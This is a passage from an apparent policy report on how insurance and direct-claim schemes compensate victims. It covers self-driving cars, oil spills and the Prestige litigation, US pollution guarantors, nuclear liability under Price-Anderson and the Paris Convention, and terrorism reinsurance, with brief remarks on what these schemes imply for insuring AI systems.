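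In September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars that can steer themselves. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 of them. Each has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Under the 2018 Act a car is not driving itself if a person needs to monitor it, so an accident in one of these taxis would fall under the ordinary rules. No other European city had launched a fully driverless passenger service by October either (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*).

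Companies must get their vehicles onto the list before they can join the government's driverless pilots, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles*, so the pilots should bring section 2 into use. The pilots depend on permits under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit rules came into force in May 2026 and that most of the rest of the Act still needed regulations in July. The government plans to implement the Act fully in 2027. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) will then replace the list with a system of authorisation, but the insurer will remain liable under section 2.

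Neither Act deals with a self-driving car that has no insurance. Section 2 generally applies only if the car is insured, and the MIB's agreements apply only if the driver is uninsured or untraced, as New Law Journal points out. A pedestrian hit by an uninsured car driving itself might therefore be worse off than one hit by an uninsured motorist. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended closing this gap before the government authorised any self-driving vehicles. The MIB is still asking the government to close it, and wants a right to recover from manufacturers so that motorists do not pay for faulty technology.

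### How far the model carries over

Motor insurers can accept these duties because they can roughly predict the cost. In 2025 they paid £11.9bn on about 2.5 million private car claims, an average of less than £5,000 each, and nearly two-thirds of the money went on damage to vehicles. With so many small claims, an insurer can estimate next year's total from past years and set premiums to cover it. Insurers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and one such event could cost more than many years of premiums.

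Self-driving cars may weaken the model. Human drivers mostly crash independently of one another, but a faulty update could make thousands of cars fail on the same day. The ABI's claims data, which go back to 2013, are little help in estimating that risk. Insurers can accept unlimited liability for injuries partly because an ordinary crash can hurt only a limited number of people. An insurer of a widely used AI system would probably insist on a cap, and the victims of a large accident would then have to share the capped amount.

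A road victim can also usually find the insurer from the number plate, through the Motor Insurance Database, although the court held in *Nagorski v Nikolics* (2021) that an entry in the database does not prove that a policy exists. An AI system has no number plate, and if copies of a model run on many companies' computers, victims may not know which company's copy harmed them, let alone who insured it.

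An AI fund could copy the MIB's procedure for a missing wrongdoer more easily than its funding. The fund could investigate claims itself and pay what a court would have awarded, without a defendant. However, the MIB can rely on millions of insured motorists to cover the cost of a small uninsured minority. According to CILT's *Record number of uninsured cars seized in the UK*, the MIB estimates that people drive about 300,000 uninsured cars each day, roughly one for every hundred policies. Even if the law required AI companies to insure, there would be far fewer of them than motorists to share the cost of a levy. A single £10bn loss would equal almost 19 years of the MIB's present levy.

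Section 2 of the 2018 Act does not depend on such a large pool. An AI insurer could likewise pay victims first and argue with the software's developer afterwards, if it had agreed a limit it could afford. The law would also need a test for when an AI system had caused the harm, which is harder to write for a system that gives advice or acts through other people than for a car that hits someone.

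## Oil spills and hazardous waste: guarantors with few defences

British motor insurers must compensate injured road users without financial limit. An oil tanker's insurer also loses almost all its policy defences, but a treaty caps its liability. That makes tanker insurance a closer model for other large accidents. The dispute over one Spanish spill shows what happens to victims whose losses far exceed the cap.

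### The tanker convention

The Centre for International Law's *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (2020) sets out the treaty usually called the Civil Liability Convention. The treaty updates a 1969 convention that governments agreed after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall. It makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless.

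The owner escapes liability if it proves that war or an exceptional and irresistible natural event caused the damage. It also escapes liability if the damage was wholly due to sabotage by a third party, or to a government's negligence in maintaining lighthouses and other navigational aids. If a victim's own negligence contributed, the owner may owe that victim less or nothing.

In return for strict liability, the owner can normally limit what it pays. The Convention measures the limit in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit recently worth roughly $1.40. For a ship of *T* gross tons, where *T* is more than 5,000, the limit for one incident is

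4,510,000 + 631 × (*T* − 5,000) SDR,

up to a maximum of 89.77m SDR, which a ship reaches at about 140,000 tons. An owner loses the right to limit if it caused the damage personally, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result.

Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or another guarantee up to this limit. The country where the ship is registered checks the cover and issues a certificate, which the ship carries on board. Countries in the Convention must also ensure that every tanker using their ports has the cover, wherever it is registered. An insurer that wants to cancel early must give the authorities three months' notice.

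The certificate names the insurer, so a fisherman with oiled nets doesn't have to ask a broker or a former director who insured the ship. The insurance money can go only to pollution claims under the Convention, so the owner's other creditors can't take it.

### What a tanker's insurer can plead

Article VII(8) lets victims claim "directly against the insurer", whether or not the owner is solvent. It then lists the defences the insurer keeps.

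| The insurer's argument | Can it use this against victims? |
|---|---|
| War, sabotage or another event excuses the owner | Yes |
| The victim's own negligence contributed to the damage | Yes |
| The claims exceed the Convention's limit | Yes, even if the owner has lost its right to limit |
| The owner caused the pollution by its own wilful misconduct | Yes |
| The owner is bankrupt or in liquidation | No |
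| The owner misled the insurer, reported the spill late or did not pay its premium | No |
| The owner has not yet paid the victims, as a pay-first clause requires | No |

The insurer can also insist on bringing the owner into the case. The victims have an independent right, and wilful misconduct is the only defence the insurer can raise based on its dealings with the owner.

Because of that one defence, victims have no claim against the insurer if an owner deliberately scuttles a tanker. Their claim against the owner is unlimited, but the owner may have no assets. An international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea fills much of this gap. It can pay when the insurer is not liable or the insured sum is too small, although its own cap has forced it to reduce payments after large spills.

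Governments have used the same model for other risks at sea. According to i-law's *Direct Action against P&I Clubs*, treaties on ships' fuel oil, passengers, hazardous cargoes and wrecks all allow direct claims against shipowners' insurers. Most of these insurers are protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, like the one in *The Fanti*. The clubs succeeded in getting direct claims removed from a draft EU directive on shipowners' insurance.

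### The *Prestige*: two claims against one insurer

The tanker *Prestige* broke in two and sank off Spain on 19 November 2002, according to the Court of Appeal's *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners’ Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024). It spilled more than 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil (La Región, *Reino Unido reconoce a la aseguradora del Prestige su derecho*, 2026) and damaged the coasts of Spain and France. The owner was a company with no other ships, so the insurer, usually known as the London P&I Club, was the obvious source of money.

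Spain had two claims against the club. The first was under the Convention, whose limits were lower in 2002. For a ship of 42,820 gross tons, the limit was about 18.9m SDR, or €22.8m, which the club paid into a Spanish court in 2003. Article VII(8) excluded the club's policy defences.

The losses were many times larger, so Spain also claimed under its own law. The Spanish criminal code makes an insurer directly liable, up to the policy limit, when its policyholder owes compensation for a crime. The *Prestige* had pollution cover of $1bn, far more than the Convention required. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the captain of a reckless offence against the environment and held the owner liable without limit and the club liable up to its policy limit.

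Reports of the sum differ. Insurance Insider's *Top Spanish court rules P&I club must pay $1.9bn Prestige claim* put the final award at €1.6bn, close to the total loss the Spanish courts assessed. The judgment Spain tried to enforce against the club was for €855m, roughly the policy limit.

| | Claim under the Convention | Claim under Spanish law |
|---|---|---|
| Why the owner was liable | Strict liability for pollution | The captain's crime |
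| The most the club could owe | About €22.8m | $1bn |
| Pay-first clause | No defence | A complete defence, according to the English courts |
| Arbitration clause | Did not bind Spain | Bound Spain, according to the English courts |
| Result | The club paid the money into court | Spain won in its own courts but cannot enforce the judgment in England |

### Spanish judgment, English award

The club's policy required arbitration in London and contained a pay-first clause. The club began arbitrations against Spain and France while the Spanish case was still under way. In 2013 the arbitrator decided that both states had to arbitrate their claims, and that the club owed them nothing until the owner had paid in full. The High Court allowed the club to enforce these awards as if they were English judgments, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary for *The Kingdom of Spain and another (Respondents)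 v The London Steam-Ship Owners'*.

The English courts had to decide whether Spanish law had given Spain an independent right or a right to enforce the owner's contract. If the right was independent, Spain could say that it had never agreed to the policy's terms. The judges decided that Spain was enforcing the contract, partly because the policy determined what the club had agreed to cover and how much it would pay. Spain therefore had to accept the policy's terms, including the pay-first clause, which defeated its claim as it had defeated the cargo owners' claims in *The Fanti*.

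Spain had good arguments on the other side. Its law bars insurers from raising many policy defences against victims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the victim merely takes over the policyholder's contract. Louisiana's statute also tied the victim's claim to the terms and limits of the policy, yet in *Watson* the US Supreme Court let Louisiana override a clause that was valid where the parties made the contract. The English courts instead focused on what the insurer had promised, and they applied English law to that question because it governed the policy.

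Spain nevertheless asked the High Court in 2019 to register its €855m judgment under the EU rules that still applied to Britain. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the British proceedings could not block recognition of the Spanish judgment, as Insurance Insider's *EU court sides with Spanish authorities over Prestige oil spill* reports. Under EU law, a clause in a liability policy about where to sue does not bind an injured person who never agreed to it. The EU court would not let an insurer avoid that protection by going to arbitration and then having a court turn the award into a judgment.

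Spain still lost in England, where the Court of Appeal ruled against it in December 2024 and the UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal on 2 May 2025. According to Law360's *Prestige* (2025), the arbitration award prevailed on English public policy grounds over the EU's rules on enforcing judgments.

### The insurer's claim against the victims

By then the club was also claiming compensation from Spain and France in two further arbitrations, arguing that the states had broken their duty to arbitrate by suing in Spain. Early in 2023 both arbitrators accepted this argument and held that the states owed the club equitable compensation, a remedy for breaking a duty that English law imposes as a matter of fairness. They also thought they had the power to forbid the states from enforcing the Spanish judgment, though only the arbitrator in the French case used it.

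The states appealed. The High Court held that state immunity prevented arbitrators from issuing such an order against a government or awarding damages in place of one. It also held that arbitrators could award equitable compensation, but the Court of Appeal then set aside the compensation as well.

On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court decided for the club. The judgment opens with the principle that a third party cannot enjoy a contract's advantages without accepting its burdens (quoted in González, *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige*, 2026). The court did not fix the amount of compensation, according to El Español's *El Supremo de Reino Unido reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora* (2026).

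González (2026), in *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige*, reported after the June hearing that the club wanted the ruling as protection in case Spain and France started a new case in another country. If Spain collected €855m from the club elsewhere, the club could seek compensation in London for that loss. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* predicts that London insurers in general will be better protected against claimants who ignore an arbitration clause and sue abroad.

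The club can fairly say that it never agreed to pay whatever a Spanish court might order. Article VII(8) of the Convention also supports the club, because it lets an insurer limit its liability even when the owner has lost the right to do so. The negotiators evidently did not want a reckless owner to expose its insurer to much larger claims. Spain's criminal-law claim extended to voluntary cover above that limit.

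But the owner had paid for that voluntary cover, and the pollution was the kind of loss it was meant to insure. The pay-first clause made the higher limit useless to victims once the owner had no money. Spain's government also has a large legal budget, while a shellfish gatherer in Galicia who sued at home under the same Spanish law could in principle face the same objections, and perhaps the insurer's same claim for compensation.

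A national legislature can therefore create a direct claim that is worth little outside its own territory. Spain could override the policy in its own courts but could not make English courts do the same, and the club was in London. The Convention claim avoided this problem because Britain and Spain had both agreed to exclude the policy defences.

### American guarantors

The United States never joined the Civil Liability Convention. Congress instead put direct claims into three federal pollution laws. All three allow these claims only against guarantors, so a victim cannot use the laws to sue an ordinary liability insurer that has certified nothing to the government, even if its policy covers the spill.

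The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 covers oil spills, and Superfund, a 1980 law, covers releases of other hazardous substances. A third law regulates sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The laws differ on whether the polluter must be bankrupt before a claimant can sue its guarantor directly.

| Law | When a victim can sue the guarantor | Which policy defences remain |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act: ships | Whether or not the polluter is solvent | Wilful misconduct, and any others the regulations allow |
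| Oil Pollution Act: offshore facilities | If the polluter has filed for bankruptcy, or has refused or failed to pay because it is insolvent | The same |
| Superfund: ships | Whether or not the polluter is solvent | Wilful misconduct |
| Superfund: other facilities | If the polluter is bankrupt or beyond the courts' reach | All |
| Hazardous waste law | If the polluter is bankrupt or beyond the courts' reach | All, except any that regulators have ruled out |

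The rules for ships resemble the Convention's. Under section 2716(f) of the Oil Pollution Act, the guarantor can use the polluter's defences and plead the polluter's wilful misconduct, but it generally cannot rely on other breaches of the policy. Section 2716(g) caps its total liability at the sum it guaranteed. Claimants must normally present their claim to the polluter or the guarantor before suing. If the claim is not settled within 90 days, they can go to court or apply to a federal oil spill fund.

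For offshore facilities, the Act originally gave claimants the same immediate right. In 1996 Congress restricted it to cases where the polluter has filed for bankruptcy, or has denied or failed to pay a claim "on the basis of being insolvent". The second condition does not require any formal insolvency procedure. The federal government can still claim its cleanup costs from the guarantor immediately.

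Superfund's rule for facilities, in section 9608(c)(2), and the hazardous waste rule, in section 6924(t), share a narrower trigger. Either the polluter must be "in bankruptcy, reorganization, or arrangement", or the claimant must have been unable, with reasonable diligence, to bring before a court a polluter "likely to be solvent at the time of judgment". The second condition covers a solvent company that has moved abroad. It is less clear whether it covers a company that is still at its old address, has no money and has not filed for bankruptcy. Congress avoided that doubt in the 1996 rule for offshore facilities.

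These two provisions also preserve the guarantor's defences under its contract with the polluter, so they are closer to the British Act of 2010 than to the tanker convention. Suppose solvent vapour from a waste site makes a neighbour ill, and the operator files for Chapter 11. The neighbour can sue the operator's insurer as guarantor, but the insurer can argue that the vapour did not cause the illness and that the policy excludes it.

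The hazardous waste law softens this by letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide which policy terms are acceptable. Under the EPA's standard insurance wording, the operator's bankruptcy does not release the insurer. The insurer must also pay any deductible (the American term for an excess), which it can then recover from the operator. Federal rules require a site to have cover of at least $1m per accident and $2m a year for injuries and property damage from sudden accidents. Landfills and similar sites also need $3m per accident and $6m a year for gradual pollution. A serious leak in a town could easily exhaust these amounts.

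The other two laws do less for injured people. The Oil Pollution Act covers cleanup, damaged property, lost earnings and harm to natural resources, but not bodily injury. Superfund mainly covers cleanup costs, and its right to sue a facility's guarantor depends on the EPA requiring the owner to have a guarantee. The agency considered such rules for hardrock mining, power generation, chemicals, and petroleum and coal products, but by the end of 2020 it had decided against all four.

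### The warning that insurers would refuse

The strongest practical objection to barring policy defences is that insurers will stop selling the cover. The Oil Pollution Act tested this. For a tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons, the Act originally set the owner's limit at $1,200 per ton or $10m, whichever was greater. A ship the size of the *Prestige* would have needed a guarantee of about $51m. The Coast Guard published its rules in July 1994, and tankers needed new certificates by 28 December.

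The P&I clubs said they would not provide the guarantees. They insured most of the world's tankers and had already accepted exposure to direct claims by giving guarantees under an earlier American pollution law. But the sums were now larger, and the Act left states free to impose unlimited liability on shipowners. The clubs feared that guarantees might expose them to claims beyond the stated cap, or require them to pay when a member had broken the club's rules. Shipowners warned that tankers would be unable to enter American ports and that the country's oil supply would suffer.

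The clubs refused to provide the guarantees, as they had said they would, but the deadline passed without the predicted halt in trade. New specialist companies in Bermuda, including Shoreline Mutual and First Line, sold the guarantees instead. The Water Quality Insurance Syndicate, a group of American insurers, also provided them, and some large companies qualified by showing that they had enough assets of their own.

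The specialists took on only part of the risk of an oil spill. A shipowner usually kept its ordinary insurance with a club and bought the guarantee as well. After a spill, the club would normally pay the claims and the guarantor would owe nothing. The guarantor's main risk was that the club would refuse to pay, for example because the owner had broken a policy condition, and the owner could not pay either. Barring policy defences thus created a separate product, which covered the risk that the main insurance would not pay.

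This is good evidence that established insurers can refuse to give guarantees without bringing an industry to a halt, but weaker evidence that someone will always replace them. Tanker owners already had large policies with the clubs, insurers had decades of data on spills, and the statute capped the guarantor's liability. A company trying to guarantee an uninsured business against a new kind of accident would have none of these advantages.

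The tanker convention supports the same conclusion. P&I clubs have backed its certificates for decades, although Article VII(8) removes nearly all their policy defences. They evidently accept this when the risk is familiar and the liability limit is firm.

Elsewhere, legislators gave way to insurers. Oil producers and insurers said the Oil Pollution Act's original $150m requirement for offshore facilities was unworkable, partly because of direct claims. In response, Congress cut the basic requirement to $35m in federal waters in 1996 and limited private claimants' direct claims to cases of insolvency or bankruptcy. A treaty on sea passengers met similar resistance because it would have made insurers cover terrorism. In 2006 governments agreed guidelines that capped this cover and let insurers exclude some causes, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

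Insurers have also withdrawn when they kept their policy defences. In the mid-1980s, many American insurers stopped covering pollution because courts were interpreting old policies broadly and cleanup costs were hard to predict. Some operators of hazardous waste sites could not find the cover that federal law required. That law had left insurers' policy defences in place, so removing them cannot explain the shortage.

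A rule against policy defences probably adds a modest cost when insurers can estimate the underlying risk, because most policyholders do not lie to their insurer or break an important condition. Uncertainty about the size of claims is a more serious obstacle. Lawmakers can reduce it by setting a firm cap, but victims of the largest accidents will then not be fully compensated. In the *Prestige* case, the club's share under the Convention was less than 2 per cent of the loss.

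## Nuclear accidents and terrorism: can victims reach a public backstop?

A direct action lets a victim claim only against the insurer. After a very large accident, much of the money may come from reinsurers or from a government that has agreed to share the insurer's losses. This makes no difference to the victim while the insurer is solvent, because the insurer owes the claim whether or not its reinsurers pay. If the insurer fails, the victim needs either a claim on the reinsurance or government money or someone else to sue.

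### Why the UK Act stops at the insurer

Suppose a chemical company with £100m of liability cover poisons a town's water and goes into liquidation. Its insurer has reinsured £90m of the risk. Under the 2010 Act the townspeople can claim against the insurer, but the insurer then fails too. The reinsurer owes its £90m to the insurer's liquidator, who shares it among all the insurer's creditors. The townspeople are in much the same position as Chaplin in 1927, except that the money is owed under the reinsurance contract rather than the wrongdoer's own policy.

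The UK Parliament left this gap deliberately. Section 15 excludes from the Act any liability that an insurer has incurred under a contract of insurance. The 1930 Act had the same exclusion, and the vast majority of those the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted wanted to keep it. They said that reinsurance arrangements were complex and that it would be hard to match particular claims to the right reinsurance policy.

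Some reinsurance covers a single named risk, such as one factory. Other contracts cover an insurer's whole business and pay only when its total losses from a year or an event exceed, say, £50m. If 300 claims together pass that figure, no claimant has a better right to the reinsurance money than the others. The insurer may also have a dozen reinsurers, each with a different share.

The case for preferring the victim is also weaker when the claim is against a reinsurer. Chaplin was competing with a motor company's lenders and suppliers, whereas the creditors of a failed insurer are mostly policyholders and accident victims with claims as good as his. British insolvency rules already put insurance claims ahead of most of a failed insurer's other unsecured debts. A right against the reinsurer would therefore mainly move money from one group of victims to another. This objection is weaker if the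 reinsurer covered only the factory that caused the harm.

### Cut-through clauses

A cut-through clause avoids the gap by having the reinsurer pay someone else directly, usually if the insurer becomes insolvent. In the example, the reinsurer might promise to pay 90 per cent of any insured claim straight to the chemical company.

The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets the company enforce that promise, even though it is not a party to the reinsurance contract, if the contract expressly says it can. The company can also enforce the promise if the promise is meant to benefit it, unless the parties did not intend the company to have that right. In either case, the contract must identify the company by name, class or description.

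Such a clause usually benefits the policyholder, not the people the policyholder has injured. Once the chemical company is in liquidation, its liquidator might collect the reinsurance money for the general creditors, because the 2010 Act passes on to victims only the company's rights against its insurer. To protect the townspeople, the clause would have to cover them as a class. Even then, the reinsurer could raise its defences under the reinsurance contract, and it might agree with the insurer to remove the clause before any victim had relied on it.

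The insurer's liquidator may also object that the clause takes an asset away from the other creditors when the insurer becomes insolvent. A reinsurer that fears paying both the victim and the liquidator has good reason to refuse the clause or charge more for it. Legislation could settle these points, but the main American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism do not give victims a claim on the public money.

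### Who pays for an American nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Act capped what they could owe after an accident and initially promised up to $500m of government money on top of $60m from private insurers. *Public Law 94-197* (1975) began phasing out the government's promise for power reactors, and the industry now funds the coverage above private insurance. The present Act, set out in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, runs until the end of 2065.

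| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers | $500m |
| Second | The operators of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.026m per reactor | About $15.01bn |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.75bn |
| Above these | Whoever Congress chooses, if it acts | No set amount |

The first three layers come to about $16.3bn. The number of reactors is from *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a July 2025 summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The average premium for the first layer is about $1.1m a year for a site with one reactor. The $500m is a lifetime limit for each site, according to *Insurance*, a page by American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the cover. Under the standard policy, the insurers' legal and investigation costs also come out of that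 limit.

CRS (2025), a briefing by Congress's research service, describes the second layer as self-insurance by the industry. Operators pay "retrospective premiums" only after an accident whose costs exceed the first layer, in equal shares for every reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' plants.

After a $3bn accident, for example, the insurers would pay $500m and the operators would owe $2.5bn, or $26.3m per reactor. But the regulations in eCFR's *Title 10* cap the charge at $24.714m per reactor per calendar year, so the operators would pay about $2.35bn in the first year and the rest in the second. If the accident used up the whole layer, the last payments would not arrive until the seventh year.

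Victims may need the money sooner. If the annual limit leaves too little for valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the funds, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has authorised it. The industry repays the advance with interest through later premiums.

### Whom the victim sues

A farmer whose land is contaminated by a nuclear accident usually cannot claim on her own insurance, because American property and liability policies exclude such accidents. She can sue the plant's operator, and the case moves to the federal court for the district where the accident happened if the operator or the NRC asks. She could also sue the maker of a faulty pump, but the money would come from the same layers of coverage, because the operator's policy covers almost anyone legally responsible for the accident.

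She cannot sue the insurers yet, because the standard policy that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) publishes bars anyone from bringing them into the case against the operator. Once she has won a judgment after a trial, or reached a written agreement with the operator and the insurers, she can recover from the insurers in her own name. The operator's bankruptcy does not release the insurers. These terms are close to the New York rule described earlier, and the second-layer policy has them too.

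If the operator goes bankrupt, the automatic stay could therefore delay a victim's claim. Nuclear operators do go bankrupt. PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed for Chapter 11 in 2019 because of wildfire claims.

### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

Normally the farmer must prove whatever her state's law requires, which may include negligence. But if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator cannot argue that it was not at fault, that she was careless, or that it is immune as a charity or public body. It also cannot argue that she sued too late, provided she sued within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of her injury and its cause. It can still argue that she failed to take reasonable steps to limit her losses.

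The NRC must find both a substantial release or level of radiation outside the site and substantial damage there. Any one of these findings meets the damage test:

- within 30 days, five or more people off the site have died or gone into hospital with clinical signs of injury from the material;
- one person has suffered, or probably will suffer, at least $2.5m of damage, or everyone together at least $5m;
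- at least 50 people have each suffered, or probably will suffer, $5,000 of damage or more, with a total of at least $1m.

No court can review the NRC's decision.

The waiver removes liability defences but, unlike the tanker convention, leaves the insurer's policy defences in place. It does not extend to claims outside the policy's terms. Under the standard policy, no one can sue the insurers unless the operator has fully complied with those terms. If the operator reported an accident late or refused to cooperate, the insurers might therefore have a defence against the farmer. Late notice is less likely to defeat her claim than Daniel Makin's, since a serious reactor accident is hard to overlook. The regulator also has proof of the policy on file, so she can find out who the insurers are.

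### Three Mile Island

The Act had its main test in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the state's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, the insurers were ready to help them. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they did not spend, which came to several thousand dollars. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

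They later settled a class action by local residents over economic losses. According to the NRC, the insurers paid about $71m in all, including litigation costs, which was about half of the $140m then available in the first layer. The second layer was therefore not needed.

The evacuated families got help without suing anyone. The Act allows the insurers and the government to make emergency payments without admitting liability or asking victims to give up their claims. The insurers can deduct these payments from any final award. Because one group of insurers covered the whole accident, nobody had to wait while insurers argued about whose policy applied.

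People who blamed the accident for cancers and other illnesses had a much harder time. The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator did not have to waive its defences. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against the injury claimants for lack of evidence that radiation had caused their illnesses, and the last litigation ended only in 2003. Even with the waiver, the claimants would have had to prove causation.

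Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can quickly pay modest, easily proved losses. But it is little evidence of how the scheme would work after a $10bn accident, when dozens of companies would have to provide the money over several years.

### Above the cap

The Act limits the total liability of everyone it covers to the sum of the layers. If an accident caused $26bn of damage, victims would be almost $10bn short and could not claim the difference from the operator, however rich it was.

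Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall and at least one plan for full compensation. In preparing the plan, the President must consider a wide range of funding sources, including taxes on particular industries. Congress commits itself in the Act to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". A victim has no practical way to enforce that commitment, because Congress would still have to approve a plan and find the money.

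Opponents of the cap argued that it unconstitutionally deprived victims of their right to damages. In *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the cap, then $560m. The court thought an assured fund, together with Congress's commitment, was a reasonable substitute for suing a utility that might run out of money. This reasoning is fair if the operator would have gone bankrupt anyway, but less convincing if it belongs to a group with enough assets to pay more, though the parent company might not have been liable.

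Victims have easier access to government money in some other parts of the nuclear industry. The Energy Department must indemnify contractors whose work involves nuclear risks, covering at least $10bn per accident, a sum that rises with inflation. The victim still sues the contractor, but the department can take over the defence and approve payment. Under a standard Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnity agreement for plutonium plants (2011), the government remains bound even if the operator becomes insolvent or breaches the agreement, which protects victims better than the private policy does.

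### The Paris Convention

Many western European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty on liability for nuclear accidents. It makes the operator strictly liable and generally stops victims from suing anyone else, such as a supplier. Under Article 6, however, victims can sue the operator's insurer or other financial guarantor if national law gives them a direct right. French law, for example, generally lets accident victims sue liability insurers directly.

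The Convention is less detailed than the tanker treaty about which policy defences an insurer may use against victims, and leaves much of this to national law. Under amendments in force since 2022, it requires operators of ordinary nuclear plants to have cover of at least €700m. If that insurance is unavailable or insufficient, the country where the plant stands must provide the money for established claims, up to the minimum. Countries that have joined a supplementary treaty also provide public funds that bring the total to €1.5bn.

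The victim therefore has some protection if both the operator and its insurer fail. Treaty law requires the state to make up the missing insurance, although how an individual claims the money depends on national procedure. The United States is not a party to the Paris Convention but belongs to a different treaty, which the NRC expects to add no more than about $57m after an American accident.

### Terrorism: money for insurers

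After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped offering terrorism cover to many businesses. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought it back by requiring insurers to offer the cover and promising them help with large losses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, describes the programme as a way to reverse an exclusion.

The Treasury pays only if its Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200m in the year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of commercial insurance. Above that, the Treasury pays 80 per cent of the losses and the insurer pays the rest. The programme stops sharing losses once the total for the year reaches $100bn.

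If an insurer with $1bn of relevant premiums owes its policyholders $700m after an attack, its deductible is $200m. The Treasury pays $400m of the other $500m, leaving the insurer to pay $300m. The policyholders claim the full $700m from the insurer and have no claim on the Treasury. If total losses stay below a set threshold, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The same paper recommends that the government run a similar loss-estimating exercise for AI.

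Someone injured in the attack has an even less direct route to the public money. A shopper hurt by a bomb might sue the shopping centre for poor security. If she wins, the centre's liability insurer pays her and then claims the Treasury's share. If the centre declined terrorism cover, which is optional, the programme pays nothing towards her claim. Another part of the Act lets people with judgments against terrorists collect from assets that the US has frozen, but those assets belong to the terrorists or their sponsors, so they aren't public money.

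One practical argument for paying insurers instead of victims is that insurers already have the staff and records to assess thousands of claims, while the Treasury would have to build a claims office or hire one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyberattacks, partly because it would cause little disruption to existing claims and contracts. Such a programme can also help victims indirectly, because a large loss is less likely to bankrupt an insurer that can pass most of it to the government.

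But reinsurance helps only where there is a valid policy, and a trigger based on terrorism excludes accidents. The Foundation notes that most cyber incidents affecting American companies probably do not count as terrorism. The $100bn limit could also be too low. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with losses of more than $240bn, although insurance would not cover all of that.

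The programme's current authorisation, which Congress passed in 2019, runs to 31 December 2027. In spring 2026 the Treasury was asking for comments for its next report on how well the programme works. Each approaching expiry is difficult for insurers, because a policy sold in the final year may still be running when federal help ends.

Congress has also paid victims of terrorism directly. Soon after the 2001 attacks, it set up a compensation fund, which paid about $7bn to injured people and the families of the dead. Applicants did not have to prove that an airline was negligent, but they generally had to give up their right to sue. The fund gave them a direct claim on public money, which the 2002 Act does not provide, but they had no such claim when the attacks happened.

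### When the operator or insurer fails

The schemes differ most when one of the companies between the victim and the backstop cannot or will not pay.

| What goes wrong | Price-Anderson | Paris Convention | Terrorism programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator or policyholder is bankrupt | The insurers still owe the money, but the victim first needs a judgment or agreement | The insurer pays, and the victim can sue it if national law allows | The victim claims on the liability policy under state law |
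| The operator or policyholder breaks the policy | The insurers may have a defence, and the operator remains liable | The state makes up the required cover if the insurer does not have to pay | If the insurer has a valid defence, there is no insured loss for the Treasury to share |
| The insurer fails | The operator still owes the missing money, up to the cap | The state makes up the required cover | The claimant turns to the insurer's insolvency or a state guaranty fund |

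Another weakness of Price-Anderson's second layer is that it depends on companies paying large bills for someone else's accident. An owner of four reactors could owe $632m. Under the standard second-layer policy in eCFR's *Title 10*, the insurers have to pay victims only the premiums they have received, plus a limited sum to cover defaults. The published form, which dates from the 1970s, sets that sum at $23.25m per accident and excludes defaults by an operator that was already bankrupt when the damage happened.

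The NRC tries to prevent defaults by making operators prove each year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or sufficient cash flow. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay the premium itself and take a lien, a form of security, over all the operator's property. It can also suspend the licence of an operator that can afford to repay the NRC but does not. Victims would receive this public money through the insurance pool, and the statute gives them no separate right to demand it from the NRC.

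A failure in the first layer is harder to repair. Each insurer in the pool is liable only for its own share, so the others do not have to cover a member that fails. If an operator ignores a request to correct a dangerous condition, the insurers can also suspend its cover from midnight at the end of the next business day after they notify the regulator. The regulator can then shut the plant. But if an accident happened before the shutdown, the second layer would still pay only for losses above the first layer. The operator would have to pay up to $500m itself, and if it was insolvent, its victims might bear that loss even though billions of dollars were available for losses above that amount.

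## Sharing a policy that is too small for all the victims

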